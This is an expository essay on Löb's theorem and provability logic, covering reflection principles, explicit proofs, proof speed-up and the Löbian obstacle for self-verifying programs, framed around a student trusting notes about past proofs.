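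Schwarz accepts that ideally rational agents already know the answer to every solvable mathematical problem, and says that working on such a problem is irrational in the same sense as forgetting. An ideal Bayesian who found the word "proved" beside the lemma in her notebook would learn only about the notebook, because she would already know whether the lemma was true. But Schwarz does not recommend this ideal to people. He thinks our evidence probably settles Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, yet says we should not be certain of the answer. What limited reasoners should believe depends partly on their limits, and credences for unproved mathematical claims need weaker laws than the standard laws of probability.

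## Löb's theorem and why a formal system cannot vouch for all its own proofs

Unlike an ideal Bayesian, who is certain of every mathematical truth without proof, a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA) can establish a statement only by proving it. Most of the ordinary reasons to distrust a stored conclusion don't apply to such a theory, since a written proof does not fade and a mechanical check catches every faulty step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb nevertheless showed that PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves.

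### How PA describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is about whole numbers, so logicians who want to discuss proofs in it first turn them into numbers. Suppose each symbol has its own number. A formula whose symbols are numbered 3, 1 and 4, in that order, can then have the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000. Anyone can recover the symbols by factoring the code, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can have a code too.

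Checking a proof is a mechanical procedure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, this lets PA express the relation "*p* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *x*". The provability statement □φ means that some number *p* stands in this relation to the code of φ. Löb's theorem depends on three facts about □:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
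- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Inner necessitation: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because an actual proof of φ has a code number, and PA can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. Distribution holds because joining proofs of φ → χ and φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ. Inner necessitation holds because the argument for necessitation is simple enough to carry out inside PA.

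None of these facts lets us infer φ from □φ. Necessitation applies only to sentences that PA proves, so it does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. Some true sentences have no proof in PA, including one Kurt Gödel constructed in 1931, which states that it is unprovable in PA.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the opposite kind of sentence, one stating that PA does prove it. Such a sentence could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is provable. At a referee's suggestion, he stated the result more generally: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

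Also at the referee's suggestion, Löb pointed out that his method produces a paradox in ordinary language. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose it is true. Then its condition holds, so the moon is made of cheese. So if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same reasoning with "provable" in place of "true", and the result is a theorem instead of a paradox.

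PA has no phrase for "this sentence", so Löb used substitution to get the same effect. Let sub(*k*, *n*) be the code of the formula that results from replacing the variable *a* with the number *n* in the formula with code *k*. Let *f* be the code of the formula "if PA proves the formula with code sub(*a*, *a*), then φ". Replacing *a* with *f* in this formula gives the sentence ψ, "if PA proves the formula with code sub(*f*, *f*), then φ". By the definition of sub, the code of ψ is sub(*f*, *f*), so ψ refers to itself.

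Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by distribution.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by inner necessitation.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □ψ → φ, from line 7 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
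9. ψ, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by necessitation.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 8 and does not depend on what φ means, so it would work just as well for a false sentence as for a true one. The argument also answers Henkin's question, because if PA proves φ ↔ □φ, it proves □φ → φ and therefore φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in PA to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this claim, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

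### What the theorem means for a stored lemma

Suppose the student's notebook contains a full PA proof of her lemma φ. PA then proves □φ → φ, because a conditional is provable whenever its second half is. But she doesn't need the conditional, since she can write φ as a line of Friday's proof, and anyone who wants the complete argument can paste Monday's proof above it. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this kind of reuse.

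Now suppose the notebook contains only the lemma φ and the word "proved", and she is certain that the note is accurate and that "proved" means "proved in PA". She then has □φ. To derive φ from this inside PA, she needs □φ → φ. The eleven lines above would turn any proof of that conditional into a proof of φ that doesn't need the note, so trying to prove the conditional is no shortcut.

PA also cannot prove the general policy "whatever PA proves is true", even when the policy is split into a separate claim for each sentence. Consider the line she miscopied on Wednesday, that if a number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. PA refutes this line, because 6 divides 4 × 3 but divides neither 4 nor 3. If PA is consistent, it never proves the miscopied line, so the claim "if PA proves the miscopied line, then the miscopied line is true" is correct, but PA cannot prove that claim. *Parametric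 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the paper was written. If PA could prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true.

A reasoner cannot derive the soundness of her theory within that same theory, even if she never makes a mistake and keeps perfect notes. But Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt anything PA proves. Someone can believe on other grounds that PA is sound, and stronger theories can prove it.

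The theorem also bears on the dispute between Chisholm and Burge. Chisholm thought that a long demonstration has hidden premises about what the reasoner remembers showing. In PA, the premise "I proved line 6" would not yield line 6 without the further premise that what PA proves is true, which PA generally cannot prove. Formal proofs don't need either premise, because each line follows from earlier lines, not from claims about having proved them. Burge thinks memory works this way in reasoning. Formal proofs show that an argument can be complete without the premises Chisholm wanted to add, though they don't show that Burge is right about people.

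### Reasoners who think about their own beliefs

The proof uses very little arithmetic once the sentence ψ is available, so the result may extend to other kinds of reasoning. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the reasoner believes that" or "the reasoner knows that". For belief, necessitation means she believes every theorem of the logic, distribution means she believes whatever follows from her beliefs, and inner necessitation means that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. If she can also consider sentences like "if I believe this sentence, then φ", Löb's argument applies to her.

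In KD45, the standard logic of belief, one can prove that the reasoner does not believe a contradiction. By necessitation, she believes this theorem, and adding Löb's theorem then makes her believe a contradiction. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever a reasoner knows is true. Adding Löb's theorem to S5 makes her know every sentence, including false ones.

Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot describe people, who can think about self-referential sentences, and he proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. One could also reply that no person satisfies the other conditions. The student does not believe everything that follows from her beliefs and may not notice some of what she believes, so Löb's argument does not prevent her from reasonably believing that her beliefs are consistent. But the difficulty arises for reasoners with fewer limitations than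 people have, so human limitations are not its source.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for a program that acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Suppose such a program can replace itself with an improved version that follows the same rule. It must first prove that whatever the new version does will be safe. The new version will do only what it has proved to be safe, so the program could approve it by proving that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions reason in PA, Löb's theorem rules this out. The program also can't check the new version's proofs one at a time, because the new version hasn't written them yet. This difficulty became known as the Löbian obstacle.

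*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts several simpler cases from earlier work. In one, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence φ that the machine is waiting to act on. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but the report establishes only that φ is provable (□φ), not φ itself. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

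In another case the machine works alone. It finds a short proof that φ is provable, and perhaps even a method that is certain to produce the proof of φ. But that proof might be far too long for the machine ever to write out. The machine is then in the same situation as the student with her one-word note, except that rederiving the result would take longer than anyone could wait, rather than an afternoon.

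Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first remedy was to give each new version a weaker theory than the last. Let PA₁ be PA with all the sentences □φ → φ added as axioms, where □ still means provability in PA. Let PA₂ be PA₁ with the corresponding sentences about PA₁, and so on. A program that reasons in PA₅ can prove that everything PA₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that reasons in PA₄. That successor can approve one that reasons in PA₃. After five replacements, the program reasons in plain PA and cannot approve another version that also reasons in PA. Starting from PA₁₀₀ would only postpone this. Each version can also prove less than the one before it, even though the replacements are meant to be improvements.

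The remedy suits someone looking back at her own notes better than a program planning its successors, because her later self is the one who needs the stronger theory. If the student reasoned in PA on Monday, in PA₁ on Tuesday, and so on, she could accept Monday's notes on Tuesday without their proofs, and by Friday she could accept everything from the four days before. She would never run out of stronger theories, but she could not show on any given day that everything she would prove that day was true.

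### The endless line of thesis advisors

Benja Fallenstein, who also worked on the obstacle, told a parable to show that the restriction makes sense. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and you ask her for the proof. She says the theorem must be true because she heard it from her thesis advisor, who uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and never states anything without having proved it. You ask for the advisor's proof, but the advisor heard the theorem from an earlier advisor, for whom the same holds. History in this world has no beginning, so the line of advisors goes back forever. Each of them has carefully established that the previous one was trustworthy, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

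If "someone who reasons as I do has proved it" counted as a proof, every advisor would have a proof, even if the theorem were 0 = 1. A formal version of this mistake is a theory PA* that contains PA and every sentence of the form "if PA* proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem also applies to PA*, so PA* proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. With the weakening theories, each advisor must instead reason in a weaker theory than her student. A mathematician who reasons in PA₅ can therefore have at most five advisors behind her, and the last must prove the theorem directly.

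The contradiction arises even though the real world has had only finitely many mathematicians, so that someone must have started the line. Fallenstein argued that ordinary mathematics can describe a world without a beginning, so a theory that allowed the advisors' reasoning could formalise the story and derive a contradiction from it. The proof of Löb's theorem does not need an infinite past either, because ψ refers directly to its own provability.

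The parable is a good argument that trust must end somewhere, but not that each link has to be weaker than the next. Suppose every entry in the student's notebook read "proved, see yesterday". The notebook has a first page, so she could follow the entries back and find out whether that page contained a proof. She would need some guarantee that the trail ends.

### Counting the layers of provability

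At a workshop in December 2013, Nik Weaver suggested a remedy that provides such a guarantee without changing the theory. If a machine may act when it has proved that an action is safe, it should also be allowed to act when it has proved □(the action is safe), or □□(the action is safe), and so on for any number of boxes.

This solves the problem of the assistant. Suppose the machine has proved that if φ holds, some action is safe. By necessitation, it can prove that this implication is provable. The assistant's report gives it □φ. By distribution, it can then prove □(the action is safe), which is now enough for it to act. It never has to derive φ or claim that PA is sound. If the assistant had established only □φ, the machine would prove □□(the action is safe), which would also be enough.

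The remedy works only if the machine knows how many boxes there are. Suppose the assistant accepts results with any number of boxes and announces φ without giving the number. The machine can conclude that φ holds with some number of boxes in front of it, but it cannot prove this for any particular number, so it is again unable to rely on an assistant that reasons exactly as it does.

Fallenstein saw a point to this failure too. If each assistant has to announce the number, one that relies on a result marked 7 must mark its own announcement with at least 8. Anyone who traces the announcements back from 8 will find a direct proof of φ after at most eight steps. The thesis advisors could not announce any number, because each would need a larger number than the advisor before her, and no whole number has infinitely many smaller ones. The student would have to write "proved, two notes back" instead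 of just "proved".

Weaver thought that counting boxes was not enough. The machine might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. Either half would allow it to act, but "φ or □φ" is not on its list. The machine could also be unable to prove a general claim even though it can prove that every instance of the claim is provable.

Weaver gives an example of such a claim. Let A(*g*) be "*g* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". PA can prove that A(*g*) is provable for every number *g*. If *g* does not code such a proof, a calculation will confirm A(*g*). If *g* does code one, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*g*). But the claim that A(*g*) holds for every *g* is the claim that PA is consistent, so a consistent PA cannot prove it.

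Ignoring the boxes would not help, because removing them can make a true sentence false. For example, PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves that" in both places leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent. Weaver's fuller proposal replaces provability in a fixed theory with assertibility, his broader notion of having a perfect justification.

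### Whether fallible reasoners need to worry

All of these cases assume the machine is certain that the assistant has made no mistake. Real hardware fails and people misread their notes, so one might object that Löb's theorem has little to do with actual reasoners. A real reasoner could treat a report as strong evidence for φ and assign φ a probability, without claiming to have derived it.

Probability also addresses the problem of the thesis advisors. If each link in the line is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a theorem that has passed through 20 links has about an 82% chance of having been passed on correctly. That chance falls towards zero as the line gets longer, so at some point a careful mathematician will ask for the proof. But this works only if she knows roughly how long the line is. If each advisor reports 99% confidence without allowing for the earlier links, the mathematician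 is no better off than a machine that does not know how many boxes there are.

Researchers working on the obstacle in 2013 accepted that real reasoners would have to use probabilities, but noted that nobody yet had a good theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They thought such a theory might make the problem disappear, though they saw no strong reason to expect this. They also pointed out that a program studying another program's source code would probably use deductive logic to reason about the code, even if it used probabilities for the hardware.

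This reply is reasonable for a program that must guarantee the safety of all its successors, but it has less force in the student's case. Löb's theorem limits what she can derive, but she can still have evidence for claims she can't derive. For example, re-proving a sample of her old lemmas can give her good evidence about the rest without assuming that PA proves only truths. It is harder to say whether a reasoner can consistently assign a high probability to the reliability of all her own reasoning.

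### Reasoners with limited proof length

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but a real reasoner can only write or check proofs up to a certain size. Critch writes □ₖφ for the claim that φ has a proof of at most *k* characters. He counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof is useless if one line is too long for any computer to store.

For a given sentence φ and a fixed length limit, PA can prove that φ is true if it has a proof within the limit. For a limit of 100 characters, this claim is written □₁₀₀φ → φ. If some text within the limit is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the claim follows. If there is no such text, PA can prove that by checking every possible text, and the claim again follows. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts to check, so nobody could use this method. A reasoner would want a single argument that covers every limit.

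Critch proves that the same problem arises when proofs are limited in length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be the maximum number of characters allowed in its proof. Suppose PA proves a single statement covering every *k*, which says that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then PA proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* beyond some threshold.

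This holds only if the allowance grows fast enough, because the argument includes the number *k*, which takes about log *k* characters to write. If the system codes its proofs efficiently, any allowance that eventually exceeds every multiple of log *k*, such as (log *k*)², is enough. Limiting the length of proofs therefore does not justify a reasoner in trusting all her own proofs, unless the limit is extremely tight.

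The same theorem also has a consequence for programs that read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Critch describes a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

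Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. To see why the programs cooperate, let *p*(*k*) be the statement that they do. If *p*(*k*) has a short enough proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes *p*(*k*) true. PA can prove this implication for all *k* from the programs' code, so by the bounded theorem it also proves *p*(*k*) for every sufficiently large *k*.

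PA can prove the step from "provable" to "true" here because the statement is about how the programs act, and they act on the proof they find. The student's lemma is different, since whether a prime divides a number does not depend on what anyone has proved.

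## Keeping a proof versus keeping a record that one existed

The student learns from the word "proved" in her notebook only that some proof of her lemma exists, and Löb's theorem limits what she can derive from that. If she still has the proof, she can make the more specific claim that this text proves the lemma. PA can always derive the lemma from a true claim of that sort. The logician Sergei Artemov built a formal logic on the difference between these two claims.

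### Pointing to a particular proof

*On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) calls □φ implicit provability, because it asserts that some number codes a proof of φ without giving the number. The explicit alternative, *t*:φ, means that *t* is a proof of φ.

For any particular *t* and φ, PA proves *t*:φ → φ. We can find the proof by mechanically checking whether *t* is a proof of φ. If it is, adding a few lines to *t* gives a proof of the conditional. If it isn't, writing out the failed check gives a PA proof that *t* is not a proof of φ, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

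The general claim that *t*:φ → φ holds for every *t* amounts to □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves φ. The method for a single *t* doesn't extend to the general claim because it begins by checking *t*, which requires a specific *t*.

Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, explains the gap in terms of nonstandard numbers. PA's axioms hold in the ordinary whole numbers, but also in larger structures that add numbers after all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, □φ can be true because one of the extra numbers fits the definition of a proof code, even though it doesn't code a proof anyone could write down. Specifying an ordinary *t* rules this out.

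### The Logic of Proofs

In 1933 Gödel proposed a logic of provability, now known as S4, that included both □φ → φ and the rule of necessitation. Together they give □(□φ → φ). If □ means "provable in PA" and φ is 0 = 1, this states that PA proves its own consistency, which is false if PA is consistent. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, recounts that Gödel suggested using explicit proofs instead in a 1938 lecture. The lecture remained unpublished until 1995, and by then Artemov had independently worked out the Logic of Proofs. It adds four principles to ordinary propositional logic:

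- Application: *s*:(φ → χ) → (*t*:φ → (*s*·*t*):χ).
- Proof checker: *t*:φ → !*t*:(*t*:φ).
- Sum: *s*:φ → (*s* + *t*):φ, and *t*:φ → (*s* + *t*):φ.
- Explicit reflection: *t*:φ → φ.

Application, the explicit version of distribution, lets a reasoner combine proofs. If *t* proves the student's lemma and *s* proves that the lemma implies Friday's theorem, then *s*·*t* proves Friday's theorem. The proof checker, the explicit version of inner necessitation, turns a proof *t* into !*t*, a proof that *t* is correct. Sum joins two proofs into one that proves whatever either of them did, so the student could merge two notebooks without losing any results. Explicit reflection lets her move from a proof to its conclusion.

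The logic also has a constant *c* for each axiom, which stands for a proof of that axiom. So whenever the logic proves φ, it also proves *p*:φ for some *p* built from the derivation. This applies to explicit reflection too, so the logic proves *c*:(*t*:φ → φ) without conflicting with Gödel's theorem.

Artemov showed that replacing each □ in a theorem of Gödel's 1933 logic with a suitable proof gives a theorem of the Logic of Proofs. *Explicit provability and constructive semantics* (2001) calls Gödel's logic the "forgetful projection" of the Logic of Proofs, meaning what is left after one erases the proofs. Gödel's principles were therefore sound for proofs a reasoner can produce, and they fail only if □ means that a proof exists somewhere.

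### Derivable and admissible rules

The student may not need the sentence □φ → φ. She could instead adopt a rule that lets her write φ once she has derived □φ. The rule is weaker than the conditional, because she can't apply it when she has merely supposed □φ.

A rule that leads from φ to χ is derivable in a theory if the theory proves φ → χ. It is admissible if the theory proves χ whenever it proves φ, so adopting the rule adds no new theorems. Every derivable rule is admissible, but some admissible rules are not derivable. One example is necessitation, which leads from φ to □φ. It is admissible in PA, but PA does not prove φ → □φ for every φ.

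The implicit reflection rule leads from □φ to φ. Suppose PA is sound. If PA proves □φ, then □φ is true, so PA also proves φ. The rule is therefore admissible, and the student will never use it to reach anything that PA could not prove without it.

But PA can't prove that the rule is safe. That would mean proving □□φ → □φ for every φ, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), it also proves □(0 = 1), the claim that PA is inconsistent, which a sound theory would not prove.

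*Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) calls a rule provably admissible if the theory can prove that some procedure turns any proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion. Its example of a rule that is admissible but not provably admissible is cut, which lets a proof use lemmas. In a suitable version of Robinson arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, cut is admissible, so every theorem has a proof without lemmas. But the theory cannot prove this, because removing the lemmas makes proofs grow too fast.

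The explicit reflection rule, which leads from *t*:φ to φ, does come with such a procedure. Let *p* be the proof of *t*:φ → φ that results from checking *t*. If *y* is a proof of *t*:φ, then *p*·*y* is a proof of φ, and PA can prove that this construction always works. Artemov recommends that designers of proof-checking software demand a similar procedure for every rule they add, because they can then convert any proof that uses the new rule into one that does not.

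### A theory that is wrong about its own proofs

The implicit rule fails in some consistent theories. Let T be PA plus the axiom □(0 = 1), which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so T is also consistent, but it is unsound because its extra axiom is false.

T proves that PA proves 0 = 1. Since T includes all of PA, T also proves that T proves 0 = 1. The implicit reflection rule would then let a reasoner conclude 0 = 1, which T does not prove, so the rule is not admissible in T.

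Explicit claims don't cause this problem. For each particular *t*, T proves that *t* is not a proof of 0 = 1. This doesn't contradict T's claim that some proof of 0 = 1 exists, because ruling out any one *t* leaves infinitely many others.

Artemov shows that a theory's explicit claims about proofs are all true if and only if the theory is consistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee that its implicit claims are true, since T is consistent but asserts that a proof exists when none does. The student therefore needs to assume less about her theory if she relies on proofs she can point to rather than on the claim that a proof exists.

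### The tower of assumptions

A reasoner needs a theory stronger than PA to prove that the implicit rule is safe for PA. PA₁, which adds every sentence □φ → φ to PA, is strong enough, because substituting □φ for φ gives the required □□φ → □φ. But she now relies on PA₁, and she needs PA₂ to prove that the corresponding rule is safe for PA₁.

Artemov calls this series the reflection tower. It continues past PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on, because one can combine all those theories and add reflection for the combination. He cites the logician Solomon Feferman's result that extending the series through every level a computable procedure can describe yields PA plus every true sentence stating that all numbers have some property that a calculation can check. These sentences include Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, and the consistency of every consistent formal theory. No mechanical procedure can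 list them all, so nobody could verify the whole tower.

Even the first level commits a reasoner who assumes PA is consistent to an infinite series of consistency claims, each stronger than the last. Suppose she assumes that PA is consistent, ¬□(0 = 1), and that the implicit rule is safe for PA. Since □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), she can derive ¬□□(0 = 1), which is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus "PA is consistent". Repeating the step gives ¬□□□(0 = 1), and so on.

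Artemov starts from the principle that nobody should be more confident in a verified result than in the system that verified it, including any assumptions made along the way. He concludes that implicit reflection cannot provide full verification. This is a serious objection for someone who wants a system to certify all its own extensions. It matters less to the student, who only wants to use notes about proofs in PA. She needs just one such extension, and if she already believes that PA is sound, she accepts what that extension adds.

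### Solovay's example

The implicit rule adds no theorems to a sound theory, but it can make some of them much easier to reach. In 2007 Rob Arthan asked on a mailing list whether reflection could shorten proofs, since several designers of theorem-proving software had proposed it. Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, answered with an example that uses a very fast-growing function:

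J(0) = 0 and J(*n* + 1) = 2^J(*n*).

J(1) through J(5) are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and J(6) has 19,729 digits. Let Φ be the sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA with a code number below J(1000)", which one can construct by the same kind of self-reference as in Löb's proof.

Suppose Φ had a proof with a number below J(1000). PA could confirm this by calculation and so prove that Φ is false. PA would then prove both Φ and its negation. So if PA is consistent, Φ has no proof below J(1000), which is what Φ states.

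Φ is also provable in PA, by checking each number below J(1000) to confirm that none codes a proof of Φ. Written out, this check is a proof of Φ whose number is slightly above J(1001) and certainly below J(1010).

PA can prove that Φ is provable without carrying out the check. If Φ has a proof below J(1000), then PA proves Φ. If it does not, checking every number below J(1000) would establish this, so PA again proves Φ. PA can express this argument in a proof with a number below J(10).

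J(10) is a generous limit. At eight binary digits per character, even a proof of a million characters has a number below J(7). A proof of Φ would need roughly J(999) binary digits or more, and J(6) already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A reasoner who accepts the implicit rule can therefore reach Φ in a few pages, even though no proof of Φ could ever be written down.

Solovay extends the example to any function *f* that PA can prove has a value for every input. For each such *f*, some theorem of PA has no proof numbered *f*(*m*) or lower, where *m* is the number of the smallest proof that the theorem is provable. Solovay did not know who had found the original example. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, credits Rohit Parikh with a similar result in 1971.

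Φ is an artificial sentence, and nothing suggests that the student's lemma has a gap like this. Pudlák (1998) notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* that, for strong theories, the only sentences logicians can show to have no short proofs are artificial ones. So the example shows that an existence claim can save an enormous amount of work, but not that it often does.

### What each kind of record costs

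Storing a proof takes space, and checking it takes time. The space depends on how the student reuses her lemmas. If she has 30 lemmas, each after the first uses the previous one twice, and she copies out the full proof at every use, the last proof will contain 2²⁹, or about 537 million, copies of the first. If she writes each proof once and refers back to it, she needs only 30 proofs. If she stores and checks a proof, she has to trust only the axioms and rules it uses.

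The note "proved in PA" takes one line and needs no checking. But the missing proof could have used any of PA's axioms, so she has to trust all of them, as well as the accuracy of the note. She may also have to trust the theory she used to show that the proof exists. Artemov gives an example in which someone uses set theory, which is much stronger than PA, to show that PA proves a sentence. To conclude that PA does prove it, they have to assume that set theory proves no false statements about which proofs exist.

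Pudlák's results on proof length also show how trusting a theory can replace a long proof. A theory can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some enormous length, but only with an enormous proof. The theory has a short proof that this statement is provable, and the statement itself has a short proof if we add the axiom that the theory is consistent.

The student can also check a proof once, keep the lemma and throw the proof away, as some proof-checking programs do. She doesn't need the implicit rule for this, because she has derived φ and not just □φ. On Friday she only has to trust that she checked the proof properly and copied the lemma correctly.

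### Short proofs that no short contradiction exists

PA cannot prove its own consistency, but for any particular length *n* it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most *n* symbols. One way to prove this is to check every text of up to that length, as in Critch's argument, but Freund and Pakhomov point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) that the number of texts grows exponentially with *n*.

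Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes a much shorter way, which he found in the 1980s. PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a limit of *n* symbols on a proof also limits how complex its sentences can be. PA can then prove that the axioms up to that complexity are true and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of such a proof is true and none is 0 = 1. The length of this argument is at most polynomial in *n* (a constant times some fixed power of *n*). The arguments for different values of *n* do not combine into a proof of full consistency, because each complexity needs its own definition of truth.

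Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also showed that the argument needs at least about *n*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0.

These results give the student a limited way to use a note without its proof. Suppose the note reads "proved in PA, 5,000 symbols". If the lemma failed for some numbers of up to 100 digits, PA could prove the failure by a fairly short calculation. Combined with the missing proof, this calculation would give a contradiction of limited length, and PA can prove that no contradiction that short exists. So PA can derive from the note that the lemma holds for all numbers of up to 100 digits. This derivation may well be longer than the lost proof, but she can construct it mechanically, while finding the proof again might take ingenuity. She could also use the same bounded consistency proof for her other notes within the limit.

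These results help only someone who already accepts what PA proves. They are not evidence that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove them too.

The method may also fail for notes about proofs in a stronger theory. Suppose that on Monday the student used PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs that this stronger theory is free of short contradictions. The conjecture is unproven, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

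Freund and Pakhomov found that PA does have such proofs if the added axiom is slow consistency. This weaker statement asserts the consistency of larger and larger parts of PA, but only as far as a certain extremely fast-growing function has values. PA cannot prove that the function always has a value, nor can it prove slow consistency. So PA can efficiently rule out short contradictions in at least one natural theory stronger than itself.

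## Accepting your own reasoning as reliable in general

If the student knows how long a lost proof was, she can recover part of what it established. But she has a notebook full of notes like this one and keeps adding to it. It would be simpler to accept once and for all that whatever she proves in PA is true. Löb's theorem prevents her from proving this in PA, so she must either assume it or settle for thinking it very probable.

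### Adding trust as an assumption

The weakest assumption of this kind is that PA is consistent. Local reflection, which consists of all the sentences □φ → φ, is stronger. It lets her conclude that 7 has some property once she knows that PA proves it does. Uniform reflection is stronger still, because for each property φ it covers all numbers in one statement:

For every *n*, if PA proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*).

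If she knows that PA proves the property for each number, she can now conclude that it holds for all numbers, which Weaver's machine could not do.

Each of these assumptions produces a stronger theory that still can't prove its own consistency, so she can repeat the process, as in Artemov's reflection tower. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939, adding a statement of consistency at each step, and Feferman later did the same with reflection principles. Repeatedly adding consistency or local reflection proves nothing beyond what that tower proves. But *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) reports Feferman's result that repeatedly adding uniform reflection proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

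Although this result seems to imply otherwise, the student can't settle every question about numbers by trusting herself often enough. A trick of Turing's shows why. Suppose she writes a program that lists the axioms of a theory U. The program checks the even numbers in order. As long as each is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture requires, it keeps adding the axioms of the next stage in the sequence. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the axiom that U itself is consistent.

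PA can prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then U proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So if she assumes that U is consistent, she can prove the conjecture in a few lines. But U is a genuine stage of the sequence only if the conjecture is true, so she would have to know that the conjecture is true before she could trust U.

Feferman also studied a stricter sequence, in which a reasoner may use a new stage only after proving at an earlier stage that the new stage's description is legitimate. Horsten writes in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* that this sequence is still much stronger than PA, but that only a theory stronger than the whole sequence can prove where it ends. Someone who accepts PA therefore can't work out from within PA how far along the sequence her trust will take her.

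The starting logic also affects which truths reflection can prove. Frittaion examines a version of arithmetic without the law that every statement is either true or false. Over that theory, even repeated uniform reflection leaves some truths unprovable.

### Whether accepting a theory commits you to trusting it

Gödel thought that the axioms gained by reflecting on a theory are "exactly as evident and justified as those with which you started". Feferman wrote that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the earlier axioms. He later wrote that anyone who accepts a theory ought to accept its reflection principles on the same fundamental grounds. The philosopher Walter Dean named this last claim the implicit commitment thesis. If it is right, a student who is justified in believing PA needs no further reasons to believe that PA proves only truths.

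Horsten finds this odd at first sight, because the reflection principles do not follow from PA, and claims that go beyond a theory normally need support of their own. Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai have tried to close the gap with two modest principles:

- A reasoner's commitments do not depend on how she words her axioms. If simple reasoning shows that she can turn every proof in one theory into a proof in another, accepting the second commits her to whatever the first does.
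- If simple reasoning shows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all among her axioms, she is committed to "φ(*n*) for every *n*".

For any particular text *t* and number *n*, PA proves that if *t* is a proof of φ(*n*), then φ(*n*). The student can therefore add all these sentences as axioms without strengthening PA, and by the first principle her commitments stay the same. By the second principle, she can then generalise over all *t* and *n*, which gives her uniform reflection.

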